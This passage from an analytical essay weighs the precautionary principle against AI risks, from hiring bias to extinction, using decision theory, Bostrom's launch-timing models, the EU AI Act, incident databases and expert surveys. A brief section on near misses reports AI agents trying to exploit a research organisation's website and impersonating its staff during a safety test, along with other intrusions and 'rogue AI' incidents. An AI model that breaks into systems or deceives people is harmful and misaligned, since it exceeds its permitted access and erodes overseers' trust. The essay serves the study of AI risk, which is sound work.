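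A regulator can also take precautions without being risk-averse. If there is a 20% chance that a solvent will kill 1,000 people, a regulator who considers only expected deaths would expect 200 deaths and may ban the solvent before anyone proves it is dangerous. She complies with the Rio principle even though she gives no extra weight to large disasters.

A third attitude, ambiguity aversion, is a dislike of unknown probabilities. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red than from one whose proportion of red balls is unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk aversion is a better basis for a principle about scientific uncertainty, though ambiguity aversion might seem the natural one.

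### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a theory of risk aversion that could replace the strong precautionary principle. It starts from expected utility, which is expected value measured in utility, a number for how much someone values an outcome. Buchak adds a risk function, r, which expresses how much weight a person gives to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. For an option with two possible outcomes, the formula is

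value = worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 95% chance of the better outcome counts as only about 90%, and the worst outcome gets the remaining weight.

In her climate example, a 6-degree rise in temperature has a utility of −10,000 for future people. Without limits on emissions, the rise has a 5% probability, and if it doesn't happen, the future is prosperous, with a utility of 500. Strict limits reduce the probability of the rise to 1% but also reduce the utility of the good future to 0.

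With r(p) = p², the values are

- no limits: −10,000 + 0.95² × 10,500 ≈ −524
- strict limits: −10,000 + 0.99² × 10,000 = −199

So a risk-averse person prefers the limits. Ordinary expected utility is −25 without limits and −100 with them, which favors leaving emissions alone. Maximin ranks the policies equally, because the worst case is −10,000 under both. This is a serious weakness in a rule for precaution, since many precautions make a disaster less likely without ruling it out.

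The benefits lost by taking precautions still matter in Buchak's theory. If the prosperous future had a utility above about 860 instead of 500, even this risk-averse person would reject the limits. Someone who maximizes expected utility would reject them at any utility above about 421. Under the strong precautionary principle, the size of the benefit would make no difference.

Buchak thinks that reasonable people can have different attitudes to risk, so a government needs to know whose to use. She argues that anyone choosing for people whose attitudes they don't know should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver needs her passengers' permission to set off with broken seat belts, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late. Future people can't give permission, so Buchak concludes that climate policy should be very risk-averse. She admits that she can't explain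 why people may complain about too much risk taken on their behalf but not about too much caution. She tentatively sets the limit of reasonable caution at giving the worse half of outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half.

### Pettigrew on extinction

In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that being more risk-averse doesn't give people more reason to prevent human extinction. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future should be among the world's highest priorities, often because that future could contain so many happy lives. But it could also contain vast numbers of miserable lives, and if value adds up across lives, a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction. Risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which on these assumptions is the miserable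 future.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how this works. Let extinction have a utility of 0, a long happy future 100, and a long miserable future −1,000. If humanity survives, the happy future has a 95% probability and the miserable one 5%. The expected utility of survival is 45, so ordinary expected utility favors preventing extinction. With r(p) = p², the value of survival is

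−1,000 + 0.95² × 1,100 ≈ −7

which is lower than the value of extinction. A risk-averse person who accepted these figures would have a reason to hasten extinction.

The result depends heavily on how bad and how likely the miserable future is. If its utility were −100 instead of −1,000, the same risk function would favor survival unless the probability of misery were above about 29%. The result also depends on whose deaths count. If only deaths among people now alive count, extinction is the worst outcome on the list, and risk aversion makes preventing it more important.

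Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction, and he leaves open which lesson to draw from his conclusion. Many people will take it as evidence that something is wrong with the ethical assumptions behind it. They could reject the idea that value simply adds up across lives, or deny that a government may kill everyone to spare later generations a small risk of misery.

Maximin would also favor extinction here, however small the probability of the miserable future, because 0 is better than −1,000. Gardiner's conditions would prevent maximin from applying, because most people care a great deal about the happy future they would be giving up, and few would accept everyone's death as a guaranteed minimum.

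## What precaution recommends about AI

People who call for precaution about AI often have different decisions in mind. Some want to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. Others want proof that hiring software is fair before an employer uses it. The table applies Manson's three parts (damage, evidence and remedy) to three decisions.

| Decision | Damage | Evidence | Strong remedy | Weak remedy |
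|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to build superintelligence | Human extinction | Many experts think it possible, and nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe | Ban development until there is good evidence of safety | Test systems, report incidents and prepare for emergencies |
| How long to delay it | Extinction if it comes too soon; deaths it could have prevented if it comes late | Estimates of both vary widely | Wait until there is good evidence of safety | Wait as long as the added safety is worth the cost |
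| Whether to use AI for hiring, policing or health advice | Discrimination, wrongful arrest, injury or death | Similar systems have caused harm | Withdraw each system until its deployer shows that it is safe | Keep using it, with audits and monitoring |

### Banning superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, which appears in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Over 50,000 people have signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. Supporters range from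 Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). One signatory writes in Asia Times that they want a global ban, whereas a 2023 campaign asked only for a temporary pause.

This is a strong-form demand because nobody has to estimate how likely extinction is, and the ban stays until there is good evidence of safety. The standard is lower than the one Blackwelder proposed to the US Senate, because scientists can reach a broad consensus without being certain. The second condition doesn't depend on evidence. A company that convinced every scientist its system was safe would still have to wait for the public to agree, which could take a while. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quotes polling in which 64% of respondents opposed developing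 superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development.

Under the weak form, a government can't refuse to require cost-effective safety tests, incident reports or emergency plans on the grounds that nobody has proved AI could cause extinction. A government could adopt all of these and a ban as well, but the two forms conflict when a system passes its tests. Suppose a developer finds nothing dangerous in its latest model and wants to train a far more capable successor. The weak form gives a further reason to stop the company only if stopping it would be cost-effective. Under the Statement, the company would have to wait until most scientists agreed that the successor would be safe. Both sides regard extinction as serious enough to justify precautions, but they disagree about the evidence condition, particularly about who has to wait when evidence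 is missing.

The weak form can also lead to a ban. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a ban that cut it by a tenth would save 80 million lives in expectation, which could justify very large sacrifices. If the risk is one in a billion, the same ban would save less than one life in expectation. The strong form leads to a ban in both cases, as long as the danger counts as possible.

Weak-form measures also work better against some dangers than others. Incident reports and emergency plans help if AI systems cause small accidents before large ones, because people can learn from the small ones. They would not help if the first failure killed everyone. Testing could help prevent such a failure, but only if tests on weaker systems predict how stronger ones will behave.

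A ban has dangers of its own. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Development might move to less cooperative states or into military programs. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, so that AI advanced explosively once the ban ended. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a control system that pushed the world toward totalitarianism.

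These dangers matter for Steel's consistency test, which rules out any version of the principle that recommends both taking and rejecting the same precaution. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to justify banning superintelligence, the mere possibility that the ban would lead to a permanent global dictatorship is enough to reject it. Supporters can avoid the contradiction by arguing that there is better evidence for extinction than for dictatorship. They may well be right, but that argument compares the likelihood of the two outcomes, which the strong form of the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

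### How long to wait

Anyone who supports a temporary ban has to decide how long it should last. Bostrom argues that waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. *Astronomical Waste*, his earlier paper, put safety far ahead of speed. It counted potential future people, while the new paper deliberately counts only people alive today.

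His simplest model assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or hold death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability of extinction, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

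Risk aversion makes less difference here than one might expect. Under Buchak's theory, with r(p) = p², the highest acceptable probability of extinction is still about 83%. But maximin would forbid the launch at any probability of extinction, because the worst case is immediate death instead of 40 more years of life.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. In his model, safety research lowers the risk by some fraction each year, but people keep dying while the launch is delayed. The table shows the best length of delay under these assumptions.

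| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The wait ends when another year of research would save fewer people than would die during that year. In Bostrom's equations, this happens when the risk falls to

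(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterward (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the wait ends at a risk of about 19%. So the 9.4-year wait in the table ends with a launch that has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

Other assumptions change the waiting times. If people value each later year of life 3% less than the year before, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and a 50% risk that research can't reduce becomes a reason never to launch. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best in both cases.

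Bostrom's most practical suggestion comes from a model in which the pace of safety research changes. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it in the research, so he expects a burst of progress that slows after a year or so. He therefore favors developing the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is almost the reverse of the Statement, under which nobody could build the system in order to study it. But his plan assumes that people can safely contain a finished superintelligence while they test it, and that competitors will give them time to do so, though he notes that the leading developers are only a few months ahead of their rivals.

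Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. The models also exaggerate how many people would die during a short delay. Their annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are still far from old age. With the actual death rate and the other assumptions unchanged, the optimal wait when the initial risk is 20% would be about ten years instead of eight months.

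Leaving out future generations matters even more. Suppose research cuts a 20% risk from AI by a tenth each year, while other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Humanity would then have the best chance of surviving if it waited about 29 years, until the risk from AI was just under 1%. Counting future people doesn't justify waiting forever either. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

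In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for publishing the analysis that favors speed while leaving the other analysis for later. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery, whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree, a condition similar to the Statement's demand for public buy-in.

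Even the wishes of people alive today don't fit the model well. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things other than more years of life, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view that only existing people's welfare matters, but thinks it's worth working out what follows from one part of a more complex view.

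The model also treats a 90% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 90% of people. Under the model, killing 7.2 billion people would therefore be justified if it let the remaining 800 million live for 1,400 years. This would horrify most people, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important.

Other commenters say the result could change if a badly designed superintelligence, or one that serves a few powerful people, made life worse than death. They say it could also change if medicine extended lives without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised the average remaining life from 40 years to 700, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough could justify a much longer wait, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

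The damage condition matters most in deciding whether to launch superintelligence or delay it. If any loss of millions of lives triggers the strong form of the precautionary principle, it recommends against both launching and delaying. If only an existential catastrophe triggers it, deaths from old age don't count and the principle clearly favors delay. The weak form allows any cost-effective delay, which could mean eight months or 29 years, depending on whose lives count.

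### Hiring, policing and health advice

Precaution can also favor action on frequent harms. The Wingspread wording covers any threat to health, so it applies to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A similar rule could cover discrimination and wrongful arrest. The company or public body using the system would then have to show that it was safe. An employer would need evidence that its hiring software treats equally qualified applicants alike, and a police force would need to know how often its face recognition identifies the wrong person.

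This burden of proof is much easier to meet than the one in the Statement. An employer can run the software on thousands of old applications and compare the results for different groups, but nobody can run a similar trial to measure the risk of human extinction.

Which AI hazards the precautionary principle covers depends on how strong the evidence and how severe the harm must be before regulators act. If they require strong evidence of danger, the principle still covers hiring software but may not cover superintelligence, whereas requiring catastrophic damage includes superintelligence and excludes hiring software. A catastrophic-risk researcher and a social scientist could therefore both support precaution and still disagree about which hazards to address first.

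For AI already in use, the two forms differ mainly in their remedies. Suppose an audit of similar products finds that some discriminate, but nobody has tested the one an employer uses. Under the strong form, the employer would have to stop using it until someone tested it. Under the weak form, the employer could keep using it while auditors checked it, as long as the check was worth its cost.

Critics who say precaution blocks useful AI have a strong argument here. Suppose a health chatbot causes 500 deaths a year through faulty advice but prevents 2,000 by persuading people to go to the hospital in time. Withdrawing it until it causes no deaths would lead to 1,500 more deaths a year. As with new drugs, regulators would hear far more about the 500 than about the people the chatbot could have saved.

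Supporters of precaution can reply that the claim of 2,000 lives saved also needs evidence. A company that has measured this benefit in a trial can meet a reasonable burden of proof, since "safe" can mean safer than what people would do without the product. Without that measurement, a company is asking patients to bear a known kind of risk for a benefit it has only assumed. This reply defends a rule that allows limited trials and compares the product with the alternatives, but not a rule that bans anything that might cause harm.

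General-purpose models are harder to judge because people use them for so many things. The US think tank AEI (2024) argues that risk frameworks based on precaution suit older AI systems better than language models, and that regulators should write rules for specific applications. This would let a hospital use a model for medical notes before anyone had shown it was safe for diagnosis. This approach is less convincing for dangers that come from what a model can do rather than where people deploy it. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, make a similar criticism of linking risk to the area of use.

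Sætra and Danaher also think that governments can deal with bias and extinction at the same time. They compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for the possible failure of its whole business model. Each risk deserves a response in proportion to its size, and for some risks the right response may be to tolerate them for now. They warn that exaggerating a risk can lead to precautions whose burdens outweigh their benefits. However, proportionality can't resolve disagreements about how large each risk is.

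### Precaution in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two aims that can conflict, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) traces risk-based regulation in EU law to environmental, health and safety hazards, where the precautionary principle justified acting under scientific uncertainty. The paper divides AI systems into those the Act prohibits, those it treats as high-risk, and the rest, which it mostly leaves unregulated.

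The Act's prohibitions are closest to the strong form of precaution. They include social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that infers employees' emotions at work. Teichmann's *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* calls them a de facto application of the precautionary principle. But a company can't lift a prohibition by showing that its product is safe, as it could if it only bore the burden of proof, because legislators have already decided that these uses are unacceptable. None of the prohibitions covers building superintelligence. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires weak-form measures such as testing and reporting serious incidents.

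High-risk systems include software for hiring, policing and credit scoring. Providers must assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level before selling a system. Teichmann compares this requirement to the ALARP duty in British safety law. The requirement puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the Wingspread wording does, but the provider only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

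A provider can exempt a system on the EU's high-risk list by judging that it poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", because the EU has not published a method for calculating risk. For example, a company that sells hiring software could estimate the software's error rate from the number of applicants who complain, even though most people never find out why they were rejected.

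Legal scholars disagree about whether the Act is too precautionary or not precautionary enough. Ebers (2024) criticizes it for not properly comparing risks and benefits and for relying too little on empirical evidence. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, likewise find that EU values and existing laws guided its drafters more than empirical knowledge did. By contrast, *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* argues that basing the Act on risk instead of rights weakens its protection of human rights.

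In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had taken effect. It moved the duties for AI in hiring, policing, education and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, as National Law Review reports, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which made compliance harder than expected, and that the changes aren't intended to reduce protection. But employers have 16 extra months to use hiring software that doesn't meet the new requirements, although discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

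The delay is compatible with the Rio wording because the legislators didn't justify it by claiming the harms were unproven. Under the strong form, missing standards would have been a reason to keep the software off the market until providers could show it was safe.

The same amendment prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They apply to systems designed for this purpose, and to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A provider therefore has to act before anyone misuses its system. But legislators didn't need to rely on scientific uncertainty, because "nudification" apps were already widespread and had harmed many people, mostly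 women.

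## Counting the harms that have been recorded

Empirical social scientists tend to rank AI hazards by the harms already on record. Two public collections hold many of those records. Human editors compile the AI Incident Database, which had numbered its incidents up to 1828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an economic organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find incidents in the news. The monitor listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards in early October, roughly ten times as many, partly because it accepts items that the database's editors would reject.

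### What counts as an incident

Each entry in the AI Incident Database must describe a specific event in which an AI system helped to cause harm, or nearly did. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. Less serious harms can qualify, such as a corrected court filing or an unjustified account suspension. A wrong answer that nobody relied on doesn't qualify. An outage that annoys thousands of users qualifies only if it leads to something worse, such as interrupted emergency care.

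Editors normally leave out forecasts and laboratory demonstrations, or file them separately as "issues". A hazard therefore isn't counted as an incident until it has hurt someone or come close. Anyone may submit a report, such as a news story, a court filing or a regulator's notice. The editors summarize its allegations but don't rule on whether every one is true.

The OECD starts from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. AI models label an event an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could. They then label each article about the event, and the event is given the most common label. About ten events a day remain after this process.

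The monitor's software classifies some entries oddly. In October 2026 it listed a speech by Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who warned that superintelligent AI could become "super dangerous". It classified the speech as a hazard, with death as the type of harm. It classified a North Korean test of an AI-guided missile as an incident, a category meant for actual harm, though the entry doesn't mention anyone being hurt. The OECD's total therefore includes some warnings about the future and can't be cited simply as a count of harms.

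### Where one incident ends

Editors of the AI Incident Database attach a second news story or a later lawsuit about the same event to the existing entry rather than creating a new incident. In September 2024 the database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Counting reports instead of incidents would have roughly quadrupled the total and given more weight to the kinds of events that get more news coverage.

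The OECD's software compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already on the list, and an AI model decides whether any of them match. The software stops adding articles to an event after four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate entries. In early October 2026, one altered video of an Indian actress appears to have had two entries on consecutive days. A leak of data on 146 loan agents at a South Korean lender also had two entries.

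Even without duplicates, incidents that each add one to the count can be very different. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026. In one, scammers reportedly used a fake picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a vet's fee. In another, an AI targeting system was reportedly involved in a deadly US strike on an Iranian primary school.

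At least 15 of the 148 cases came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. A similar search in other small countries might well turn up as many cases.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and news in English. They expect it to miss harms that happen inside private organizations or look like ordinary administration. When biased hiring software rejects an applicant, the harm often happens inside a private organization and looks like a routine decision.

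### Incidents per what?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The yearly total was under 100 before 2022. The OECD's monthly incident count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

Incidents rose by 55% in a year, but whether AI became more dangerous to use depends on how much its use grew. Incidents per use fell by about 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. Neither collection measures use, and Atherton and McGregor advise against comparing safety records without such a measure.

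The OECD measures incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news, and it reports that this share has recently fallen even though they seem to get more attention. This is little evidence about safety, since the share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share while others decline or come and go. A theme can lose coverage because the harm became rarer or because the media no longer considered it newsworthy.

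### Severity is a separate choice

Ranking hazards by incident count ignores severity, which is equivalent to setting the severity exponent to 0. Most social scientists who study AI do give severity considerable weight, but they tend to consider only hazards that have already caused recorded harm. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, calls for immediate action on lost jobs, bias and concentrated computing power because these harms are observable. It dismisses existential risk as speculative, but doesn't deny that extinction would be severe.

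In the four-hazard example, ignoring severity puts extinction last, whereas counting only recorded harms removes it from the list. If ten years of records contain only deaths from faulty advice, faulty advice ranks first whether the severity exponent is 0, 1 or 2, because it is the only hazard left.

Chance can also distort a record that takes severity into account. The infrastructure failure kills 10,000 people once a century on average, or 100 a year. It would happen in about one decade in ten. The record for that decade would show 1,000 deaths a year from the failure, twice as many as from faulty advice, while the records for the other nine would show none.

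Several researchers have tried to add severity ratings to the existing counts. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses an AI model to rate each incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 types of harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. MIT reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two expert reviewers. The ratings cover single incidents, so they miss harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

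Levels like these still don't show how many minor harms equal one catastrophe. Health economists make this kind of comparison for illness and death by counting years of healthy life lost. They count a death as the years the person would otherwise have lived in good health, and an illness as its length multiplied by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). Suppose a year's record contains 122 incidents with one victim each. Each scam causes three months of depression (weight 0.2), each wrongful arrest causes a year of anxiety (weight 0.3), and each death takes away 45 healthy years.

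| Harm | Incidents | Healthy years lost per victim | Healthy years lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Wrongful arrests | 20 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Deaths | 2 | 45 | 90 |

Scams account for 82% of the incidents and 5% of the lost health. But how the harms rank depends on counting victims accurately. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. Even if each lost a tenth as much health as the scam victims in the table, together they would have lost 100 healthy years, about as many as everyone in the table combined.

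Healthy years are also a poor measure of injustice. Biased software may deny an applicant a job without measurably harming their health, so this weighting would give much discrimination a value close to zero. Social scientists who adopted it would have to rank some of the harms they study most near the bottom, or measure them separately.

### The case for counting

Courts, companies and regulators can help people whose harms have been recorded. When police in Florida arrested a commercial crabber after an allegedly false facial recognition match, there was a specific man to compensate and a police practice to change. People can also check recorded harms in a way they can't check an estimated 10% chance of extinction. Readers can consult the reports attached to an entry, and editors can remove the entry if it turns out that no AI was involved.

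Supporters of counting recorded harms also worry that attention to speculative dangers detracts from remedies. The dispute intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the post drew over 110 million views. Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% in support of Coxon.

The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that AI is already causing harm and that talk of extinction has made matters worse. He thinks a decade of such warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time. He considers that concentration of power highly dangerous in itself. In *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?*, he lists deepfake pornography, phishing and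 surveillance among present harms.

Marcus may be right that the warnings work as advertising, but rising investment doesn't show it, since investors may have expected AI to make money anyway. He rejects the extinction estimates partly because there is no record of such an event. He also argues that even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over would need a way to kill everyone, and that he has never seen anyone who fears this explain with any sophistication how it would do so. This is a disagreement about probability, so he could keep counting present harms and still change his mind about extinction if someone gave him a convincing explanation.

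The more common complaint is that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about doomsday and address the risks AI already poses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people shouldn't care about both.

Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from current harms in an experiment published in 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people exposed to stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This is good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide among dangers.

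Money and legislative time are more limited than concern, though, so a senator can be as worried about biased hiring software as before and still spend a committee's only hearing on extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the experiment leaves such questions open, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

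*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each premise of the complaint that discussing existential risk draws attention away from immediate harms, and finds the complaint largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. This weakens the complaint without refuting it, because attention to immediate harms might otherwise have grown faster. Slow remedies don't prove that attention was diverted. The EU postponed its rules for hiring and policing software because technical standards weren't ready, which could have happened without any discussion of extinction.

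### What a quiet record can show

A record is much better at showing that a hazard exists than at showing that it doesn't. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year would be missing from about 90% of ten-year records.

Ten years without an event limit how high its yearly chance could plausibly be. If that chance is p in every year, the probability of ten quiet years is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 26%. Any higher yearly chance would make ten quiet years less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 26% the upper limit at 95% confidence. This limit is not an estimate of the yearly chance, because people would also see ten quiet years if the event were impossible.

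The table applies this limit to an infrastructure failure that would kill 10,000 people.

| Years without a failure | Highest yearly chance at 95% confidence | Expected deaths per year at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |

In the four-hazard example, faulty advice killed 500 people a year. To show from the record alone that the infrastructure failure causes fewer expected deaths than that, we would need almost 60 years without one. For a pandemic that kills 100 million people, we would need about 600,000 years. Extinction is even harder to assess this way, because nobody would be left to record it.

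*Humanity in the Age of AI* argues that people should become more skeptical of a near-term catastrophe because, after 60 years, AI has not begun to improve itself recursively or to pursue misaligned goals strategically. If every one of those years had been equally dangerous, this record would put an upper limit of about 5% on the yearly chance of catastrophe. But the programs of the 1970s could not have escaped anyone's control. If only the AI systems of the last three years were capable enough to be dangerous, the limit rises to 63%.

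A record without a catastrophe should still change the minds of people who expected one almost at once, but it should hardly affect people who think one is unlikely in any given year. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and that it will never cause one. After ten years without a catastrophe, they should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 10%. If the dangerous case is instead a 1% chance each year, the same ten years should lower its probability only to about 47%.

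Physicists could set a low upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe from the Brookhaven collider because the Moon has survived cosmic rays for so long. AI researchers have no natural experiment of that length, so the limits they can set are far higher.

### Near misses

When accidents are rare, engineers can learn from the ones that almost happened. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, but only if something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Editors can record a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually don't record one that detects the fault and shuts itself down.

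In 2026 AI models entered, or tried to enter, real computer systems during tests. In one case, the database's incident 1828, AI agents tried to exploit the website of the research organization Epoch AI and impersonated its staff during a safety test in late October. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents, most of which are not known to have caused real-world harm.

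These numbers are hard to interpret. In principle, the frequency of disasters is the frequency of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a disaster. If there are 200 near misses a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a disaster, disasters should happen about once every 50 years. The number of near misses may be known roughly, but no one has a good estimate of the chance that one becomes a disaster.

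Even a large number of harmless incidents in one year doesn't show that a disaster is unlikely the next year. Suppose there were 30,000 incidents in one year and none was a disaster. If the incidents are independent, the chance that any one incident is a disaster is at most about 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. But another 30,000 incidents at that rate would produce three disasters on average. The harmless incidents therefore put no tighter limit on next year's disasters than a single year without a disaster does, and if the number of incidents keeps growing, the limit gets looser.

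Companies don't find every near miss promptly, either. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A low count might mean that little went wrong or that few people were looking.

People with different expectations also draw different lessons from the same near miss. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Newport considers an attack on the AI company Hugging Face a good example of what to fear from AI in the near future, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Someone who fears extinction could cite the same attack as a sign that developers can't reliably control their models.

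The attack partly supports both readings, because an initial failure is only the first of the steps to extinction that Sienicki and Sienicki describe. Intrusions during tests are evidence that the initial failure can happen, and the months that passed at OpenAI are some evidence that people might be slow to stop one. But no intrusion so far has been a test of whether humanity could survive a failure that nobody stopped, which is the step where Marcus finds the argument for extinction weakest.

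## One expert panel's AI risks ranked in several ways

When there is no record of past events to count, researchers can ask specialists what they expect. Saeri and colleagues did this for 24 AI risks in a survey published in June 2026. The answers were detailed enough to rank the risks in several ways, and the rankings differ.

### How the panel answered

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group, and repetition gives experts a chance to notice definitions they misread. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings, other experts' written reasons and AI-generated summaries of those reasons.

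For each risk, each expert distributed 100 points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. In terms of deaths, substantial harm meant 1 to 99, severe harm meant up to a million, and catastrophic harm meant more than a million. The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new protections against AI risks, and once for a future with "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by governments and companies. The main results are for business as usual.

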